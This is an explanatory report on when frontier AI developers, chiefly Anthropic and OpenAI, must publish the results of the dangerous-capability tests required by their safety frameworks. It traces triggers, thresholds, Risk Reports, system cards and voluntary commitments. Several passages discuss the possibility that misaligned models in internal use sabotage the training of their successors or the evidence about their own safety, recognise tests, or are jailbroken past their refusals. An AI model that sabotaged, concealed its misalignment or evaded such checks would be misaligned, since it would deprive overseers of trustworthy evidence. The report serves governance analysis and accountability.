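# When safety tests required by AI developers' frameworks must be made public

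## How a triggered test becomes, or does not become, a public document

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states when it will test its frontier models for severe dangers, which results would call for stronger protection, and what it will do if a model produces them. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

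The dangers in question are that a model could help people build biological or chemical weapons, break into well-defended computer systems, or take over much of the work of AI research. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared the developers' policies. The elements it found included a timetable for tests, an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during them, and conditions under which the company would halt deployment or development.

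A framework describes what a developer intends to do, but the results of a particular test start inside the company. They become public only if a further promise or a legal rule requires disclosure, or if the company volunteers them.

### From trigger to publication

The process starts with an evaluation trigger, an event or measurement that obliges a developer, under its framework, to test a model. Triggers commonly track a gain in ability or the passing of time, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had one of each kind. The company had to run full tests on a model once it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through them, which meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. A fourfold rise in effective compute means that the new model does as well on the relevant tasks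 as the old one would have done if Anthropic had trained it with four times as much computing power. The company counted the other improvements in calendar time because it had no measure of their effect. The interval had earlier been three months, and Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Neither trigger depended on whether the company planned to release the model.

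Once a model meets a trigger, the developer runs a triggered evaluation, a test of dangerous capabilities or of the safeguards around them. In a capability test, specialists give the model tasks an attacker would need done. They must also try to get its best performance, since a poor score may only reflect a poor attempt. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger protections (Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level). One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

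Staff then write up the evidence for the decision-makers. Anthropic called its report on what a model could do the Capability Report (OpenAI's term is Capabilities Report) and its report on how well the company had protected the model the Safeguards Report. Senior people use this evidence to determine whether the model has reached a threshold or whether its safeguards suffice. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made this determination. If they chose to deploy, they first had to share the decision and the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. If the company could not show that a model was well short of a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

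The last step, if it happens, is a public document. This is usually a system card or model card, which accompanies a model's release and describes its testing and limits. A company may also announce a determination separately. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

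A publication duty is a promise or legal rule that requires a developer to make something public after a specified event or on a specified date. That event is often different from the one that triggered the test. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a gain in ability or the passage of six months triggered a test, but the company promised to publish summaries of its Capability and Safeguards Reports "when we deploy a model". For models that it did not deploy publicly, the company wrote in a footnote that it would likely share evaluation details with a US government body instead.

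Between the two there can be a long period of internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A model can therefore be tested, reported on and given a determination, and then used daily for months, before anything obliges the company to publish. Some of the risk is already present during that period. Anthropic expects in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the near-term danger of sabotage by misaligned AI, meaning systems with aims their makers did not intend, will apply mostly to models in heavy use inside major AI companies. Such models could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety.

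### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company's model meets an evaluation trigger. The company tests the model on 1 March and, for simplicity, reaches its determination the same day. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the determination would ideally come within about a month of the trigger. Staff begin using the model on 10 March, and the company releases it to the public on 1 June.

If publication is due at release, the determination stays inside the company for 92 days, and the company uses the model internally for the last 83 of them. If the company instead decides never to release the model, publication never falls due, and the company breaks no promise by not publishing. Each week the launch is postponed also delays the publication deadline by a week.

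Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the risk from its models, every three to six months. If the invented company kept the same schedule and had published its previous report on 1 February, the next would be due between 1 May and 1 August.

| Publication rule | Model released on 1 June | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 1 June, 92 days after the test | No date |
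| Every three to six months, internal models included | 1 May to 1 August, 61 to 153 days after the test | The same dates |
| Within 30 days of finding, on 10 March, that an internal model poses significantly greater risk | By 9 April, 39 days after the test | By 9 April |

The schedule does not always lead to faster publication. A report on 1 August would come two months after the launch. Under the schedule, publication doesn't depend on a launch, but this applies only to the models it covers. Anthropic's schedule covers every publicly deployed model, but it covers an internal model only if the company has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those of models in an earlier report. Without that determination, a report on 1 May could omit the invented model. The next report would be due by 1 November, five months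 after the release, though a system card would normally have appeared by then.

A Risk Report describes the company's position on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so a report published on 1 May may cover nothing after 1 April. The hypothetical model was in use by then. If staff had started using it on 10 April, the report could have omitted it, however risky it was.

Anthropic narrows that gap with a separate rule, shown in the last row of the table. The company promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that it has an internal model whose risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. This is the most demanding of the three rules for a model that stays in-house. It also depends most on the company's own judgement, because the 30 days begin only when the company concludes that the model is riskier, and outsiders cannot independently tell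 when it should have reached that conclusion.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Promises to publish test results are slightly older than the frameworks. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, as Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The introduction to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states broadly that companies should assess the risks of their systems before introducing them to the public and make the results public, but the commitment itself, the sixth of eight, is narrower. The companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations they had conducted, with dangerous capabilities covered "to the extent that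 these are responsible to publicly disclose".

A model was "within scope" if it was more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. The text's examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promise to report did not cover models that a company did not release, whatever the tests had found. For released models, the company decided how much it could responsibly disclose.

The second set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Chinese and Emirati ones, agreed to at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced the agreement on 21 May 2024 in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Under the text archived by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories would assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, as appropriate,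 before and during training. Under point VII, they would "provide public transparency" on how they carried out these commitments, unless doing so would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to ...". They should still share more detailed information that they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

So the duty to assess lasts for a model's whole life, but the duty of transparency isn't tied to any date or event. The only firm deadline was for the frameworks themselves, which the companies were to publish by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The exception to transparency, which each company applies for itself, can also be read in two ways. If the phrase about disproportion applies to both grounds, a company must disclose despite a slight added risk when the public benefit is large. If it applies only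 to the commercial ground, any added risk is enough to justify withholding information.

All of this was voluntary, and companies do not always publish the promised document when they release a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, after internal tests, and had not published a model card by 9 April. The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and statutes such as California's SB 53 have since added legal duties.

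### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

The people who run and judge these tests work for the company that wants to deploy the model, and even if they are honest, they may be wrong. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under a framework, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the model, and it recorded the gap in its internal Capability Report. An outside specialist could have checked that judgement, but only with the test methods as well as the conclusion. Because such checks require more than scores, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists items such as which internal groups and outside bodies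 will do the testing, what resources they have, and how many weeks or months they get.

Accountability is a separate reason to publish, and it would hold even if every test were flawless. A framework is a company's promise about its own conduct. If the company doesn't disclose that a threshold was crossed or how it responded, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept that promise, and it can lower its standards without damaging its reputation. The people who would suffer from a catastrophic misuse never agreed to the risk, so they have a claim to know how the company judged it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Nolan and Kahn that if developers break such voluntary promises, lawmakers will have to impose transparency requirements and enforce them. Publication has limits as a means of accountability. GovAI values Anthropic's Risk Reports for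 their transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

The strongest argument against publication is the risk of misuse, because the detail readers need to check a report could also help an attacker. For a biologist to verify that a model gives no real help with a pathogen, the company would have to disclose which steps it tested, where the model did well and what got past its refusals, all of which an attacker could use. Once published, the information could not be taken back. In 2025, Anthropic treated its list of specific weapons-related capabilities of concern as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

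A related worry is that publication could help someone steal a model. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can run the model without its developer's controls. A full Safeguards Report describes the defences a thief would have to beat, and news that a model has reached a dangerous threshold shows thieves that it is worth stealing. This creates a tension within the White House commitments, in which companies promised both to publish reports and to guard unreleased weights as core intellectual property.

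The commercial argument against disclosure also bears on the public interest. Detailed results can show competitors how far a developer has come and which methods worked. A company that discloses alone helps rivals that reveal nothing, and if the more careful developers lose ground as a result, the public is no safer. Tight publication deadlines could also make tests less thorough. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness.

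Most of these objections are to publishing detail. A company can disclose when it tested a model, which thresholds it tested against and what it concluded, without revealing instructions that someone could misuse. Anthropic's 2026 policy takes roughly this approach. The company may remove passages before publication for legal, intellectual property, public safety, privacy or other reasons, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to briefly explain why.

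The objections are harder to answer when the model is unreleased, because revealing that it exists and has crossed a threshold gives rivals and thieves new information. Under the Seoul provision for trusted actors, the company can tell a government what it will not tell the public. This addresses much of the worry about misuse and theft, but it does less for accountability, because citizens must then trust the government's assessment instead of the company's.

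## Anthropic: from internal capability reports to scheduled Risk Reports

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has had two systems for reporting test results. Under the first, introduced in October 2024, staff wrote a report on a model after full testing, and the company had to publish a summary if it deployed the model. Under the second, which began in February 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every few months, whether or not it has released anything new. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, was the last version to use the first system.

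### Testing a model under version 2.2

Version 2.2 used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that became stricter as models became more dangerous. Each level had a Deployment Standard to prevent misuse and a Security Standard to prevent theft of a model's weights. When version 2.2 took effect, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, the default level, and tests were meant to determine whether ASL-2 protections were still enough.

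Testing began with a preliminary assessment, in which staff checked only whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through full testing. A model met this standard if there had been a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. If neither applied, Anthropic had no duty to test further, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a full assessment.

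In a full assessment, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could later make. Staff had to map the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse the model and argue that they had tested every serious one. Their tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and they had to check that poor scores did not come from badly designed tests. They also had to try to get useful results out of the model with the resources a realistic attacker would have. They used a version without safety training for this, because an attacker might steal the model or jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its restrictions). Finally, they had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round of tests.

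Staff put all of this in the Capability Report, where they argued that the threshold was sufficiently far away and recommended what to do about deployment. Anthropic had not set a threshold for cyber attacks, but it promised to document "any salient results" from cyber tests alongside the report.

Those who wanted to keep the weaker protections had to show that the model was well below a threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would move it up to ASL-3 and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. The company expected that it might spend a long time unable to show whether a model was dangerous. If an assessment placed a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

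Anthropic asked internal teams and outside experts to comment on the report and on the decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, generally to improve later assessments. It expected to ask for comments before the decision only on "high-stakes issues". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the comments before a deployment went ahead, but the policy gave them no vote on the deployment.

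### Proving that the safeguards work

Once a model needed ASL-3 protection, Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report for each standard that applied. Meeting the Deployment Standard depended heavily on red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. The company had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information from the system that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other tools they could use. Anthropic also had to build several layers of defence, repair breaches quickly, and specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was staying within the accepted range.

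The Security Standard required Anthropic to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It did not require Anthropic to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or a small number of non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected meeting the standard to require the work of roughly 5–10% of its employees.

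Version 2.2 made this standard easier to meet by changing one point in the earlier text. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that the main weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It first activated ASL-3 that same month.

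The two officers who decided on Capability Reports also decided on Safeguards Reports, and again informed the board and the trust before going ahead. Anthropic had to review and reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. If it could not show that the safeguards met the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further training. It could first try interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those did not reduce the risk enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

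### What staff, the government and the public received

Ordinary staff received summaries of both reports, and a smaller group received versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic also promised to notify a US government body if a model required stronger protection than ASL-2. This commitment applied once the company determined that a model needed such protection, even if nobody outside the company would ever use the model.

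Anthropic described its promise to the public in two ways. In the executive summary, it said it would release "key materials related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", which could be taken to mean the reports themselves. In section 7.2, which contains the detailed commitment, it promised "key information", including "summaries of related Capability and Safeguards reports when we deploy a model". Anthropic therefore had to publish summaries rather than the reports. Section 7.2 didn't specify how long a summary had to be or what it had to contain, so a few paragraphs with no test scores could have met the requirement.

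Anthropic also made two less prominent promises. Its ASL-2 Deployment Standard included publishing model cards describing the capabilities, limits and evaluations of "significant new models". The company also promised to "share an update on our progress" around the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That update would be due whether or not Anthropic released the model, but the company did not say who would receive it.

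### Three disclosures under the old system

The first public reference to a Capability Report appears in Anthropic's review of its own compliance, published on 15 October 2024, the day its policy introduced these reports. The company listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's previous version. Two of them, described earlier, were tests that finished three days late and evaluations that lacked basic techniques. Third, Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy that specified them. Fourth, its tests in one domain were not designed to establish a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between a model and a threshold. Its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

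Anthropic wrote that "our internal Capability Report" disclosed the missing techniques. In its update log, Anthropic refers readers to overviews of its assessments of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but through April 2026 the log has no entry announcing the report's publication. This is weak evidence that the report stayed internal, because the log also has no entry for the Safeguards Report of May 2025, which Anthropic published.

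Anthropic published the Safeguards Report when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, although its policy required only a summary. To meet the Deployment Standard, which mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons, the company had developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic later wrote that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, and that when it could not tell whether a model had passed it, it had adopted the safeguards as a precaution. The company found the Safeguards Report useful for its own understanding and for explaining the risks to the public, and in 2026 it called the report a "proto-Risk Report".

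The last of the three disclosures concerned sabotage by the model. Under version 2.2, a model would reach the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic then had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The threshold did not require Anthropic to publish this explanation.

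In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For this reason, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. On 10 February, it published what it called the "external-facing version" of the report for Opus 4.6.

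Anthropic thus published an argument about sabotage before the policy required it to write one. Anthropic had found it hard to judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher. The newer promise depended instead on whether one model was clearly more capable than another, which was easier to judge. The words "external-facing version" suggest that a fuller version existed internally, but the announcement does not describe how the two differed.

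### Why Anthropic replaced the system

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) followed two weeks later, on 24 February. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. The most relevant to reporting was that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected.

Anthropic gave biology as an example. By early 2026, its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A report focused on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold was therefore of limited use, because Anthropic often could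 not tell for the most important models.

The other two reasons had more to do with safeguards. Anthropic wrote that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also thought that one company might be unable to achieve the protections for more advanced models alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

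Anthropic's old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 instead separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

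This changed what Anthropic had to prove in a report. In a Safeguards Report, staff had compared the company's protections with a standard set in advance. Version 3.0 has no such list of required controls for future models, so in a Risk Report Anthropic has to argue from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable or worth taking. The case for publishing that argument is stronger when test results are ambiguous, because outside experts may interpret them differently.

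### What a Risk Report contains

The required contents of a Risk Report have stayed much the same from version 3.0 to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In each report, the company must explain how it chose the threats it examined and give the evidence, including test results, for every model covered. It must also describe the protections in place and how well they work. A Risk Report therefore covers the subjects of both older reports.

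The company must then estimate how much risk remains from each threat after those protections. It must discuss whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds in its industry-wide recommendations and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding standards. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Version 2.2 did not require this last judgement in either of its reports.

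In each report, Anthropic must also describe notable changes in its protections since the previous one, including temporary lapses. If it began using a covered model internally between two reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given later information. It must also report any missed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned safety improvements. Readers can therefore compare what the company described in one report with what it admits in the next.

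Anthropic may judge that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but want to proceed partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then compare its models and protections with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to inform the public and press for regulation. If the argument that its models add little risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and inform both bodies promptly afterwards.

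The policy is more permissive here than version 2.2, which imposed restrictions if Anthropic failed to prove that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic can now state publicly that the risk is high and continue, provided that it makes its case and gets any necessary approvals. It still promises to delay development and deployment in some circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

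Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is very different from a test score compared with a threshold. Its section on misalignment runs to more than 60 pages and builds its case from eight claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Its confidence varies by claim. It considers existing controls "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has pervasive, undiscovered misalignment.

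The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. The report's graded judgements give a reader more information than a finding that a model is below a threshold. They are also harder to prove wrong, because a protection rated "somewhat likely" to work can fail without showing that the estimate was mistaken.

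### When a report is due

The interval of three to six months has not changed since version 3.0, but the coverage date is new in version 3.4. Under version 3.0, a report had to cover every model that was publicly deployed when the report was published. Anthropic wanted to make the reports thorough without having to include very recent developments at short notice.

The drawback is a longer maximum wait, which was six months under version 3.0. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a report's coverage date, publishes that report 30 days later and then takes the full six months to publish the next one, the model may not appear in a Risk Report until almost seven months after its release.

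Anthropic published its first Risk Report along with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the models in the August report the "July 15th models". If 15 July was the coverage date, Anthropic had to publish by 14 August, within six months of the first report.

Certain events require Anthropic to publish earlier. One is publicly deploying a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Another is determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, which starts the 30-day deadline described earlier. In both cases, Anthropic must publish an analysis of that model rather than a full Risk Report. It changed the conditions for these analyses between February and July.

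| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular publication | Summaries of Capability and Safeguards Reports when Anthropic deploys a model | Risk Report every three to six months | Risk Report every three to six months, with a coverage date up to 30 days earlier |
| Extra publication for a new public model | None | If significantly more capable than the models in the latest Risk Report | If significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
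| Extra publication for an internal model | None; evaluation details would probably go to a US government body | Within 30 days of determining that it could pose significant risks beyond those of public models | Within 30 days of determining that its misalignment or automated research risks significantly exceed those of every model publicly analysed |
| Staff access to the fullest version | A subset of staff, with minimal redactions | All regular-clearance staff, unredacted | At least 200 employees, unredacted |

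Suppose that a Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then releases model B, which is far more capable, and analyses it in a system card. A month later it releases model C, which is slightly better than B. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of C as well, because it compared C with A. Version 3.4 compares C with B instead, so no additional discussion is required. This spares the company from repeating much the same analysis for similar models. It also means that a brief discussion of one model in a system card can raise the level of capability at which the next model requires a discussion.

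The rule for internal models changed in a similar way and now covers fewer risks. In version 3.0, it covered risks from any of the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, only risks from misalignment or automated research bring an internal model under the rule. Anthropic may have dropped the weapons risks because outsiders can't easily misuse a model they can't access, although a thief could still take the weights. In the changelog entry for version 3.3, in May, Anthropic said only that it had refined its approach to these updates.

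The new system also has no fixed trigger for tests. The old triggers, a fourfold rise in effective compute and a six-month interval, now appear only in the record of past changes. Previously, Anthropic tested a model and then reported on it. Now each Risk Report must include evaluations of every model it covers, so the reporting schedule largely determines when testing must be complete. The policy sets no testing date for internal models outside the scope of the reports, though the company could hardly judge their risks without some form of assessment.

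### Risk Reports and system cards

Anthropic states that Risk Reports have "significant content in common with system cards". A system card covers one model, while a Risk Report covers the company's models together and assesses the total risk given the company's protections. Anthropic aims to make Risk Reports more thorough than system cards and applicable for several months. If a new model requires analysis before the next Risk Report, a system card can contain it.

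This arrangement depends on Anthropic continuing to publish system cards, and version 3.4 does not require this. Anthropic treats the cards as an established practice when it notes that, "unlike system cards", Risk Reports will not come out with each new model. Version 2.2 explicitly committed Anthropic to publishing model cards for significant new models, as well as the summaries due on deployment. If Anthropic now releases a model that is not significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, its policy requires no document on the day of release. The model must appear in a later Risk Report, though laws may require something sooner.

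The new system requires more disclosure in other respects. Under version 2.2, the summary for a publicly deployed model could be brief and did not have to be updated. Risk Reports must revisit every publicly deployed model and describe changes in its protections. This matters when a danger becomes apparent only after release, or when a company relaxes a safeguard it announced at launch.

### Reactions, and the policy in practice

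GovAI valued the Risk Reports for their transparency, despite their reliance on self-reporting, and hoped other companies would adopt them. It worried that competitors would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. On balance, it thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not follow in practice. Whether the update did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

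In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi described the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and argued that readers ultimately have to trust Anthropic because it can change the contents at any time. Even so, he counted the regular Risk Reports among the "soft 'commitments'" that seemed to matter most.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite by someone at Anthropic, anticipates the complaint that the company had abandoned "hard commitments". It replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A footnote in version 2.2 supports this, saying that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent measures and posed a serious risk to the world. But the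 footnote is about safeguards, and does not mention that the company might stop publishing a summary with each deployment.

Anthropic is free to revise the policy, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, recording each change in a changelog. Some changes added to its obligations. In version 3.2, for example, the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review, and in version 3.4 it promised to disclose every redaction. Other changes, the coverage date and the narrower rule for internal models, reduced what it had to report. The board must approve all changes after consulting the trust, but neither body has to consult the public.

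The threshold for automated AI research changed more than once. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (nine times nine). AI that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not be enough, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration.

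In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, using a document outside the policy, an amended filing for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an earlier amendment had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the expected course of the company's research.

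METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Whichever date is right, version 3.4 sets no separate deadline for announcing such a determination. The 30-day rule applies to a model in internal use, but Anthropic had based its finding on models it did not yet have. The company would have had to discuss the threshold in its next Risk Report, due by February 2027. Investors and the public learned of it sooner because of the stock market filing.

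On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that Anthropic planned to publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of the speed of its AI progress, including where the company stood against the policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Those releases would have triggered summaries under the old rules. Risk Reports remain due during the pause under version 3.4, though they need not include every model that the company uses only internally.

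## OpenAI: from the Preparedness scorecard to system cards

OpenAI publishes the results of its dangerous-capability tests mostly in system cards. The tests fall under its Preparedness Framework, which it has published in two versions, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In the beta, OpenAI condensed the results into a scorecard of risk levels. In version 2, it replaced the scorecard with two internal reports and described in a single paragraph what it would tell the public.

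### The scorecard, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI (2023) introduced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 as "a living document". The company planned to test its models at least every time effective training compute doubled, whereas Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. The scorecard listed two ratings for each area, one before safeguards were added and one after.

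These ratings were mainly for people inside the company. OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which had to send regular reports summarising the latest evidence and recommending changes to a new Safety Advisory Group drawn from different parts of the company. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said it could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing one only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI could therefore deploy a model rated high without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its rating to medium.

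OpenAI published the ratings in system cards. The card for o1, a 2024 reasoning model, listed its risk as medium for weapons and persuasion and low for the other two areas.

OpenAI produced the second rating by running the capability tests again on the model with safeguards, a method it later called "flawed". The company did not explain the flaw, but it is probably that the rating shows little about how hard an attacker would have to work to get past the model's refusals. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a test made of such questions, so its rating will fall even if the refusals are easy to bypass.

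Version 2 also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because, OpenAI said, they had played no part in its operations. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the old rule, under which only models that scored medium or lower could be released. The change also gives readers less information, because models that would once have scored "low" or "medium" can now all appear as "below High".

The meaning of "high" also changed. The beta barred OpenAI from releasing models that scored above medium with their safeguards in place, and better safeguards could lower that score. In version 2, High describes what a model can do without safeguards. Better safeguards therefore don't change the level, but they determine whether OpenAI may deploy the model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing models it judged to be high risk, having previously refused to release anything above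 medium, but the two ratings are not directly comparable.

### From a test to a decision under version 2

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework addresses "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, for instance by giving people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no clear precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it develops a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it.

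The framework has no compute trigger like the one in the beta. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- any agent, including a significant one for internal use only, that substantially advances the capability frontier
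- a major change to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, that makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable
- a minor update or a smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

If OpenAI's forecasts suggest severe risk before release, it also picks a version of the model to test during development. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

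OpenAI starts with what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

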